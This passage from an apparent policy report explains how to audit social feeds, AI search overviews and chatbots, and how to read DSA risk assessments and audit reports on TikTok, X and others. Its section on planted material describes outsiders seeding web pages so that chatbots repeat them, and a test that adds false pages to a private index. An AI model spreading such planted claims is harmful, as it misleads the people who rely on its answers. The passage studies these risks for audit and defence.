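Unannounced tests address the problem more directly. A regulator could disclose 40 test accounts to the company and keep another 40, with the same habits, secret. If fraud videos made up 8 percent of the disclosed accounts' feeds and 12 percent of the secret ones', with the same variation as before, the gap would again be 4 points, give or take 2.6. Chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, and the regulator could ask the company for its records of how it treated each account. The regulator could seal a list of the secret accounts before the test and open it afterwards so that the company could check the result.

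Volunteers who share their feeds through a browser extension are harder for a platform to single out than test accounts, because their accounts have years of ordinary use. But the platform may be able to detect the extension, so a regulator would still benefit from comparing volunteers' feeds with those of secret test accounts.

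## Auditing search engines and chatbots that write answers

A researcher can audit a feed by recording its posts in order and counting them, but a written answer has less to count. Suppose a search engine answers the resident's question with "The town's water meets all legal limits for lead" and links to three pages. The model may have merged facts from two of those pages, or written the sentence from its training without using any of them. The next person to ask may get a different sentence with different links.

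An auditor has to measure five things: how often the service writes an answer, which sources it uses, whether the cited pages support each claim, what the answer leaves out from its sources, and whether the answer is correct. A service can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Asking the same question again

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, measured how much answers vary on Reddit Answers, which writes them from posts on the discussion site Reddit. They sent it the same 10,000 queries three times, about five hours apart. Two runs of the same query used exactly the same source posts 41.8 percent of the time for queries based on posts in large communities, and 24.6 percent of the time for small communities.

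Two runs for the large communities gave almost identical answers in 89.6 percent of cases when they used the same posts, but in only one of 8,657 pairs when the posts differed. Nearly all the variation therefore came from the software's retrieval of posts, not from the model's writing. An auditor who wants to know why two residents got different answers should look first at what the service retrieved, although services that search the whole web may behave differently.

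Repeated runs reveal how stable each answer is but, like many videos from one account's feed, they add less information about the overall rate than their number suggests. Suppose an auditor runs 200 queries ten times each and gets 2,000 answers, and runs of the same query have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 would mean that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree. The design effect is then

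1 + (10 − 1) × 0.6 = 6.4

and the 2,000 answers carry as much information as about 313 independent ones (2,000/6.4). If 20 percent of the answers contain an error, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/313) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. An auditor who treated all 2,000 answers as independent would report a margin of 1.8 points. More runs would barely help, because even an unlimited number of runs of these 200 queries would be worth only 333 independent answers (200/0.6). Running 400 queries five times each also produces 2,000 answers, but narrows the margin to 3.2 points.

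Repeating a question is more useful for finding occasional errors. If a chatbot wrongly calls the water safe in one run out of ten, a single run misses the error 90 percent of the time, while ten runs have a 65 percent chance of catching it. A company that receives a complaint, asks the question once and gets a good answer has therefore learned little about whether the complaint was right.

### When an answer appears

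How often Google shows an AI Overview depends heavily on which searches the auditor tries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches, more than half of them about sports. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used questions about baby care and pregnancy from a public collection of Bing searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) took questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing chatbots. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used everyday questions in English and Chinese on Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu.

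| Audit | Searches sent to Google | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending US searches, March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 real queries, originally collected around 2018 | 57.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 questions on baby care and pregnancy, April 2025 | 84% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | 96.4% |
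| Li and colleagues | 499 everyday questions in each language, June–July 2026 | 97.6% in Chinese, 97.0% in English |

Phrasing explains much of this range. In Xu and colleagues' data, overviews appeared for 64.7 percent of searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest. Someone who types "is the tap water safe" is thus more likely to get a written answer than someone who types "tap water lead". Topic also matters, with rates of 7.5 percent for politics and 26.6 percent for health. Google says it shows fewer overviews on sensitive subjects but does not publish its criteria. Only Google knows how often people make each kind of search, so outsiders should report rates by type of query rather than a single figure for the whole service.

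The language of a question can matter even more than its phrasing. Baidu wrote an answer for 82 percent of the Chinese questions and 4 percent of the English ones.

An auditor also has to record what appears on the screen, not just the page's code. Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16 percent of the hidden overviews had little to do with the question, compared with 1 percent of the visible ones, and they often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Counting them would overstate the errors users see. They are also evidence that Google filters some answers after writing them, and a regulator could ask about this step.

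### Which sources an answer uses

A page can rank well in the ordinary search results without being cited in the AI overview. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited only 44.4 percent of the top five results for health questions. Conversely, Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of the sites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

The two audits seem to disagree about the quality of the cited sources. Xu and colleagues used credibility scores from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of websites. Cited sites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all first-page results. Agnoli and colleagues checked health pages for features such as a qualified author, and the cited pages did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria. The overviews relied more on commercial health publishers and less on universities and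 government bodies.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that scoring whole sites is too coarse, but the baseline may explain part of the difference. In Xu and colleagues' own data, the cited sites also scored slightly lower than the top five results, at 0.734 against 0.740. Overviews therefore use better sources than a reader would find by opening every link on the page, but not better than the first few links.

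An auditor should also measure how heavily citations concentrate on a few sites. Li and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every cited site appears equally often and approaches 1 if a single site gets nearly all the citations. For Chinese questions, the coefficient was 0.895 on Baidu and 0.500 on Google. Baidu owned the three sites it cited most, and one of them received 27.1 percent of all citations. The researchers counted these sites separately, so grouping them by owner would make the concentration even higher.

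A reader who judges the diversity of an answer's sources by counting the links will tend to overestimate it. Five newspapers may all have printed the same press release, or the service may list a source but hardly use it. Huang and colleagues split overviews into single facts and used a language model to estimate how far each cited page supported them. Social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points lower than the average source in the same overview, and Wikipedia scored 5 points higher. The method partly favours long pages, because it takes the best-matching passage from each, and it doesn't measure whether a neglected forum post deserved more attention.

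An auditor can adjust for unequal use by calculating an effective number of sources:

effective number = 1/(sum of the squared shares of claims)

Suppose an answer links to eight pages. The water company's report supplies 65 percent of the claims, and the other seven pages supply 5 percent each. The effective number of sources is 1/(0.65² + 7 × 0.05²), or about 2.3. The formula doesn't account for copying, so it gives the same result even if the other seven pages merely repeat the report and the true number is one.

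Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Of all the sites that Baidu and Google cited for the Chinese questions, only about 3 percent were cited by both, yet the two services' answers had similar embeddings. This similarity is weak evidence that the separate sources led to the same conclusions, because contradictory answers can also have similar embeddings. For example, "the water is safe" and "the water is not safe" share a topic and most of their words.

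### Whether the citation supports the claim

Xu and colleagues carried out the largest of these citation checks. They used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, each stating one fact, and to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The model gave every claim one of five labels:

- Clear (84.6 percent): a cited page directly supports the claim.
- Vague (4.4 percent): the pages support it only in broader terms.
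- Ambiguous (1.4 percent): the pages contradict each other.
- Incorrect (2.7 percent): a page contradicts the claim.
- Omitted (7.0 percent): none of the pages mentions it.

In one overview, Google described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The last three labels together cover 11.0 percent of claims, a figure that probably overstates the problem. The researchers did not collect the text of social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers copied them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported. An auditor can avoid this second error by saving the answer and its cited pages at the same time.

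Agnoli and colleagues report a far worse result for health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7 percent of cited statements. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8 percent of all statements.

Harder questions and a larger unit of text are two likely reasons for the gap. The health overviews averaged 283 words and about seven statements, or roughly 40 words per statement, and one unsupported detail can make a whole statement fail. If each claim has an 89 percent chance of support, a statement that combines three independent claims has a 70 percent chance of being fully supported. The health audit was also stricter because it looked for support in the pages attached to a statement, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. A regulator comparing two companies therefore has to use the same unit and the same rule for both.

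### What the answer leaves out

Every summary omits something, so the auditor has to decide in advance which omissions matter. For the tap-water question, the auditor might read the four sources and list five essential points: the measured lead level, the sampling site (the treatment works), the lead that old pipes can add, the district affected, and how to get a tap tested. An answer that gives only the first two scores 40 percent. The auditor can then check the retrieved passages to see whether the model dropped the missing points or the search never found them.

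Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each HealthBench question. The overviews earned 21.6 percent of the available points for completeness. The criteria were meant for somewhat longer chatbot responses, so the low score partly reflects the overviews' short format.

Hu and colleagues checked whether answers advised consulting a health professional. The advice appeared in 11 percent of overviews and 7 percent of featured snippets. These figures are hard to judge because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody has settled which answers need such advice. An answer about when babies start to crawl, for example, may not need it.

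An answer can also keep a source's facts but lose the kind of evidence the source offered. Reddit Answers typically drew on about seven communities per answer, but within those communities' discussions it favoured comments that were already prominent or used formal or directive language. Goyal and colleagues found that it was less likely to select personal experience, and that the model then removed much of the first-person wording from the comments it did select. A mother's post that her own tap tested high for lead could become "some residents report concerns". A claim-by-claim check would find support for that sentence, even though it no longer tells the reader that somebody tested a tap.

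### Whether the answer is correct

Checking that sources support a claim does not establish that it is true, since the cited page may be wrong, and a claim without support may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well the sources supported an overview and how it scored on the physicians' criteria (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without sources scored about the same as those with sources (40.4 percent against 39.2). Google attached no sources to 17.6 percent of overviews on high-risk questions and 6.4 percent of those on low-risk ones, although this difference shrank when the researchers used only short questions.

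One explanation is that the model writes mainly from its training and the service adds matching links afterwards. Another is that the cited pages are out of date or disagree with medical consensus. An auditor with access to the system could test the first explanation by removing the cited pages and asking again. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on them. Without such access, the auditor has to check correctness separately from citations.

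An audit also has to check for specific errors. The physicians' criteria included a general test that an answer contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4 percent of the overviews it applied to passed. But for 2,065 overviews, the physicians had also named a particular inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of those overviews made such a claim, including some that had passed the general test. Overviews did much better in emergencies, where 94.9 percent referred people to care with suitable urgency.

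Where no expert is available, an auditor can look for contradictions between two answers. Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, the older extracts taken from a single page, on the 322 searches where Google showed both. The two were inconsistent in 33 percent of cases. Only about 2 percent of the pairs were direct opposites, such as "safe" and "unsafe", while 19 percent gave different numbers or times and 12 percent differed in other ways, such as the conditions they attached to the same advice. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't show which one, and this method can miss errors that both answers share.

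The largest study of AI assistants' answers about news is still the one the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope months after his death, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

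The headline figure of 45 percent is a poor measure of false news because it includes answers whose only fault was poor attribution. Gemini's 76 percent, by far the worst result, was largely due to sourcing problems. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, which gives them an interest in the result. The evaluation took place in June and July 2025, and companies have since replaced the models, so these figures are a baseline for later tests, not a current error rate.

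The EBU said it wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other groups have taken up parts of the work, including the Media and Journalism Research Center, whose *AI Information Map* (2026) tests which sources ten AI systems show people who ask about news and politics in Hungary.

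### Using a language model as the grader

Few auditors could pay people to check 98,020 claims, so most large audits use a language model, as feed audits do. In Xu and colleagues' audit, two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The model was less reliable at the earlier step of splitting the overviews into claims. It missed about 17 percent of the facts in the overviews, so the audit could not assess whether the sources supported those facts.

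If a grader makes errors mostly in one direction, an auditor can correct the total. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a model built to compare statements with source documents. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67 to be supported and HallOumi only 54. HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1 percent) and wrongly passed 3 of the other 33 (9.1 percent). In the full audit, it passed 47.1 percent. The corrected share is

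(measured share − wrongly passed)/(recognised − wrongly passed) = (0.471 − 0.091)/(0.761 − 0.091) ≈ 0.567

This correction raises the published estimate from 47.1 to 56.7 percent. The confidence interval is wide, from 45.3 to 68.6 percent, because the correction relies on few human judgments. Having people check 400 statements would narrow the interval far more than having HallOumi grade more overviews.

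Hu and colleagues relied on people for almost all the judgments in their study, partly because a model's ratings had agreed only moderately with human ratings in a similar study. But human judgment is also an imperfect standard. When Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a grader of medical answers, it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with each other.

It is safer to use a model to check whether a cited page supports a claim than to check whether the claim is correct. The model can compare the claim with the page, but without a reference it has to judge correctness from its training, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

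### Personalisation and wording

Most of these audits measured what a user with no personal history would see. Xu and colleagues began every search in a browser with no history. Hu and colleagues stayed logged out and found no significant differences between five locations. These precautions make results easier to compare, but they don't show how answers change for someone whose account has years of searches or whose chatbot draws on earlier conversations.

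Auditors can test this with paired accounts, as they do for feeds. One account might have a history of complaints about the water company and the other a history of football questions. Auditors must ask the same question several times from each account, because answers vary even when nothing about the user changes.

The wording of a question can also hint at the answer a user hopes for. Hu and colleagues tested this by writing 157 questions in three versions, such as whether juice is safe for infants, whether it is unsafe, and whether infants can have it. They found no evidence that the overviews simply echoed the slant of the question. This is a good result for Google, but the test covered only one subject and simple yes-or-no questions.

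### Planted material

Outsiders can publish pages hoping that chatbots will repeat them. A company may publish a "best water filters" list with its own product at the top, and a government may spread propaganda through sites that look like local news. The risk is greatest on subjects with few reliable pages, such as the water supply of a small town.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. It classified about 16 percent of the sources as AI-generated. This shows that chatbots cite mass-produced text, which readers may mistake for independent reporting. The figure doesn't measure manipulation, since honest publishers may also use AI and some propaganda may be written by hand.

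Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, tested a more clear-cut case by asking six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that three produced full summaries with links and quotes, in some cases after opening pages which stated that the outlets were under sanctions. The test shows that these chatbots lacked an effective block. An auditor would also need to ask neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, because questions that name the outlets do not show how often the same material reaches people who did not ask for it.

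Audits can sometimes pick up signs of planted claims, especially if they repeat the same questions every month. Suppose the claim that a town's lead tests are fraudulent appears in 2 percent of answers in March and 30 percent in April, and the new answers all cite three recently created sites with nearly identical text. The auditor has good reason to investigate, but cannot tell from the answers alone who runs the sites or why. A real residents' campaign that shared one press release could produce the same pattern. If the model learned the claim in training, there may be no citation to follow, and the auditor will see only that the answer is wrong.

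A company could let auditors test its chatbot's defences by adding marked pages containing false claims to a private copy of its index. The auditors could then count how often the answers repeat the claims, and check whether adding more reliable pages on the subject lowers the rate. They should not post the false claims on the public web, where people might believe them.

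## Judging a company's risk assessment and its auditor's report

Outside tests can show what a feed or chatbot does, but they rarely show what the company knew about a problem or tried to do about it. The DSA requires very large services to publish an account of both every year, along with a report by an auditor they hire. Readers without access to the system can still learn a lot from these documents, mainly by comparing what the company set out to change with what it measured.

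### The yearly cycle

1. The company assesses its systemic risks. For each one, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, which gives the inherent risk, meaning the level before any safeguards. It must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.
2. It chooses mitigation measures, which must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. It then rates the residual risk, the level that remains.
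3. It pays an independent auditor, who gives an opinion on each legal obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements.
4. The company answers in an audit implementation report. It can refuse a recommendation but must explain why.
5. It publishes the documents, usually in late November, and may black out confidential passages.

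| Document | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Does the company rate each harm separately? Does it examine its own ranking as a cause? |
| Mitigation measures | What should the measure change, and did the company measure that? Compared with what? |
| Audit report | Which obligations did the auditor skip? Whose definitions did the auditor use? Did the auditor test the system or read about it? |
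| Audit implementation report | Which recommendations did the company refuse? How will anyone know whether the others worked? |

Suppose the company behind the resident's feed accepts that it may be burying local news, and promises to rank local newspapers higher. The number of local stories that residents saw before and after the change would be much better evidence of success than the number of newspapers in the company's partnership programme.

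### TikTok's evidence about repetition

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment contains this kind of mismatch. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company handled what it calls "Concentrated Content", which is similar videos, for instance about dieting or sadness, that break no rule but may harm someone who sees many of them. TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can damage well-being.

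TikTok rated this risk only as part of a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also included extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category Medium-High before mitigation and Medium afterwards, with one set of ratings covering both minors and adults. If TikTok had sharply reduced dangerous challenges but done nothing about repetition, the category's rating could still have fallen.

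TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is dispersion, software meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. The company does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence for the Medium rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so Isola concludes that the removal figures don't show whether dispersion works.

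Suppose a teenager watches 200 videos in a day, of which 60 are permitted videos about dieting and 2 break the rules. If TikTok removes those 2, its removal figures go up, but the teenager still sees 60 dieting videos. A more useful figure would be the share of users for whom one such theme makes up more than, say, 20% of the videos they see, with and without dispersion.

In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) note that TikTok's 2026 assessment also reports labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but that it is unclear whether this was all such content on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all its AI-generated videos if it hosted 80 million of them, but fewer than one in ten if it hosted 800 million.

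TikTok has had the means to produce better evidence about repetition. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review that described a control group of about 10 percent of users. TikTok had withheld from this group design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing these users with the rest would show how far the changes reduced repetition. According to the review, the control group had included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022, which makes such an experiment hard to defend. A company could instead compare two strengths of a safeguard, so that nobody goes without it.

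### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is isolation or body image. The findings cover both TikTok's risk assessment and its mitigation measures.

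Investigators tested what TikTok's removal figures did not cover. Martin reports that they obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. In the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says the button stops working because the algorithm gives priority to viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

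TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort its platform's architecture, in a statement quoted in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). It also says it gives users direct control over what they see. The quoted statement includes no figures on how often the feed repeats a theme, which is the main point in dispute.

The case was still open in early December 2026. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok.

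The Commission's findings match the gap in TikTok's report, but outsiders cannot yet check them. Officials told reporters that they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot manipulate the tests. That is a fair reason to hide the test accounts, but the Commission could publish how many accounts it used and how much of each feed repeated a theme. The findings also combine two claims that need different evidence. Evidence that the feed repeats themes does not establish how much harm the repetition does. The weaker claim, that TikTok did not properly assess the risk, could be true even if the harm turned out to be small.

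A company takes a legal risk by writing a frank assessment. When the European Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design in February 2026, it listed the company's own risk assessment reports among its evidence. Companies therefore have a reason to keep these reports vague. A regulator could counter this by treating a vague assessment as a breach in itself.

### What the auditors checked

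An independent auditor should have noticed that TikTok's evidence did not match its safeguard. But KPMG, the accounting firm that audited TikTok in the first round, gave no opinion on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that KPMG had skipped six provisions on which the Commission was investigating TikTok. Readers of an audit report should look for such gaps before counting the favourable opinions.

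The methods behind the remaining opinions also vary. Solarova and colleagues studied four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. KPMG wrote the one on TikTok, and EY, another accounting firm, wrote those on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The auditors followed a standard with roots in financial auditing, under which they inspect records, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. These methods work for a payroll system, where a check that works one day will normally work the next, but they are less suitable for a feed whose software keeps learning from new data.

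The DSA requires platforms to let users choose between the recommender options they offer. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings affected them, but did not report by how much. KPMG wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year.

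TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, whereas the other platforms received positive ones although their systems were about as hard to check. Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors may be inconsistent in how they treat uncertainty. The pattern is worrying but rests on little evidence, because only one of the four reports contained such an admission, and that report came from a different firm than the others. KPMG, which audited TikTok, may have been stricter, or TikTok may have kept worse records. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

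Another weakness is that auditors often judge a company by its own definitions. The DSA bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" are under 18. In its audit of Meta, EY took this to mean the age the user had stated, so a 13-year-old who enters a false birth year counts as an adult. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. According to Holznagel, Facebook starts suspending users at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, so it could check whether Facebook followed this rule but not whether the rule was good enough.

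Companies also define terms differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The option to change a recommender system must be "directly and easily accessible". Chapman reports that Pinterest took this to mean one click from a pop-up, while Snapchat's owner took it to mean tools available to all users. TikTok blacked out its definition.

Readers can also mistake a favourable opinion on recommender systems for approval of the feed. In its YouTube report, EY says it gives no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not consistently work as intended. The accounting firms KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag and argues that auditors should test algorithms precisely because they may be unreliable. The criticism is fair, because EU audit rules require tests of algorithmic systems whenever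 the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance.

### Why auditors withhold opinions

KPMG followed a common practice when it skipped the provisions under investigation at TikTok. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. Its stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. EY left out 14 provisions for Facebook on these grounds.

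In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The firms have not admitted this, but it is plausible.

The auditors' stated reason for skipping obligations under investigation is weak, because auditors rarely see all the evidence and can deal with that by stating what they examined and up to what date. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows them to skip an obligation because a regulator is investigating it, and notes that EY reported that Meta cooperated fully. Auditors who worry about contradicting the Commission on the law could still publish the facts. KPMG, for instance, could have reported how TikTok measured repetition and left the Commission to decide whether that was lawful.

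### How X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did give opinions on matters under investigation. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. Of the 19 services audited in that round, only X received negative opinions on these duties.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its data but did not produce it. Under its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for assessing this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving such posts up may also create risks.

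X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. In its implementation report, it argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the law was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation and so did not follow up on FTI's findings.

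X may have had other reasons for the change, such as price, and companies are free to change auditors. But BDO belonged to the European Contact Group, so X could expect it to withhold those opinions. Albert asks whether the system suffers from "audit capture", in which auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. One case is not enough to establish that, and auditors do not always lose a client after giving a negative opinion. FTI has rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running.

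FTI's audit of X also fell far short of a full test of the feed. Chapman reports that FTI did not run its planned tests of X's recommender systems because the necessary resources were missing. So even the most critical first-round audit found mainly that X lacked proper assessments, not that its ranking caused harm.

### Comparing one year with the next

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in both rounds. KPMG sells such audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement.

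| Opinions | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, by obligation | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments, by obligation | 17% | 15% |
| Negative, by obligation | 11% | 6% |
| Negative overall, by service | 84% | 83% |

The three shares by obligation add up to 100 percent in each round, so KPMG appears to have left out the opinions that auditors withheld. This can make compliance look better than it is. Suppose auditors examine 100 obligations and give 72 positive opinions, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If they instead withhold 5 of the negative opinions, only 95 opinions remain. The negative share falls to about 6 percent and the positive share rises to about 76 percent, although no company has improved. Auditors withheld opinions in both rounds, so this example shows what could happen but not how much of the real change came from withheld opinions.

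The two rounds also cover different services, 19 in the first and 23 in the second. One newcomer, the adult site Stripchat, had an entirely positive result. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation within the article. KPMG did the same for Wikipedia, which went from no negative opinions to the highest share of negative opinions of any service. The counting method may explain part of that change. A fairer comparison would follow the same 19 services and report withheld opinions separately.

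An audit's overall opinion can be a misleading summary of its findings. In X's second audit, BDO gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

Results for particular duties are more informative than the averages. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, only 30 percent of the 2025 opinions were positive, and auditors withheld an opinion in 17 percent of cases. Auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems, whereas a year earlier 13 to 25 percent were negative, depending on the provision. That may reflect better disclosure, but auditors still found that many platforms did not adequately explain how they weight the factors in their rankings. Results got worse on the duty to tell people what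 happened to their reports of illegal content, where negative opinions rose from 15 to 43 percent.

Some companies had not published their 2026 reports by 1 December, so it is too early to compare that round with the others. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their child protection against guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. They also found that X mostly treats AI-made sexual images as a risk from material created elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, made such images. Any assessment that places the cause of a risk outside the company's own system deserves suspicion.

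### Proposed repairs

Common definitions and metrics would make the reports easier to compare. Chapman proposes shared definitions of the main legal terms and minimum standards for data and evidence. Regulators could require every video platform to report how much of each user's feed repeats a sensitive theme, and could ask OpenAI what share of ChatGPT's claims the cited pages support.

Companies judged by a fixed metric have an incentive to improve the number rather than the service. If regulators counted only runs of five similar videos, a platform could place one cat video after every four about dieting. No run would reach five, yet 80 percent of the feed would be about dieting. Regulators therefore need several measures and should revise them periodically. Solarova and colleagues also warn that rigid standards might not suit different platforms or keep up with changes to their algorithms.

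Mandatory behavioural tests would address the biggest weakness in current audits by requiring auditors to observe what the system does. Solarova and colleagues favour such tests, even though the tests are technically difficult and often use unrealistic accounts. Auditors would still need to review documents, because the tests cannot check a company's security or staffing.

A badly designed test could also lead an auditor to fault a company that obeys the law. To check for illegal profiling of minors, Solarova and colleagues suggest comparing accounts of minors and adults with the same interests, and concluding that profiling occurs unless the minors are shown significantly fewer advertisements matching those interests. Suppose such advertisements average 20 percent of what 10 minors' accounts are shown and 30 percent of what 10 adults' accounts are shown, with a standard deviation of 15 points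 in each group. The margin of error is about 13 points, so the 10-point gap is not significant, and the auditor would report profiling because the sample was small. A better test would compare minors who have different interests. If those who like gaming are shown more gaming advertisements than those who like fitness, the auditor has positive evidence that the platform is using their interests.

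Rotating auditors is meant to stop them from growing too close to the companies they audit. X's case shows that rotation can also remove a critical auditor if the company controls the timing. A fixed term of, say, three years would be safer if the company could not end it early without the regulator's consent. Rotation alone would not change much, because EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits and all three belong to the group that advises withholding opinions.

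If a regulator chose the auditors, that would address the conflict of interest more directly. The companies could still pay, through a levy like the supervisory fee the Commission already charges them. Who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has to please whoever awards it. If the Commission awarded the contracts, auditors might hesitate to clear a company it was prosecuting. An independent body could avoid both problems by drawing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, though it would need to find enough firms able to test a recommender system.

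Legislators would probably have to amend the DSA to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The Commission could act sooner on auditors who withhold an opinion because an investigation is open, by stating publicly that they must still examine the obligation. Albert and Holznagel both criticise this practice, and Albert noted after the second round that the Commission had not formally addressed it.

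## Contesting a demotion, an omission or a false answer

Risk assessments and audits cover a service as a whole, so even a good audit may not help the newspaper whose lead-pipe story fell in the rankings. The newspaper needs contestability, the ability to challenge a selection and have someone review and change it. It has to notice that something happened, learn why, reach a reviewer who can change the outcome, and get a remedy while it still matters. EU law provides part of this to some complainants.

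| Complainant | Notice | Reason | Reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author whose post a platform demotes under its rules | Required, often missing | Required | Platform, dispute body, court | Restored visibility, which a dispute body cannot enforce |
| Author whose post simply scores low | None | General ranking criteria only | None | None |
| Person named in search results | Easy: search for the name | The linked page is visible | Search engine, privacy regulator, court | Removal from searches for the name |
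| Person whom a chatbot describes falsely | Often only by chance | Usually none | Company, privacy regulator, court | Correction or a ban on repeating the claim, both hard to carry out |
| Publisher that a service never selects | None | None | Usually none | None |

### When a platform demotes a post

The Digital Services Act gives authors three steps:

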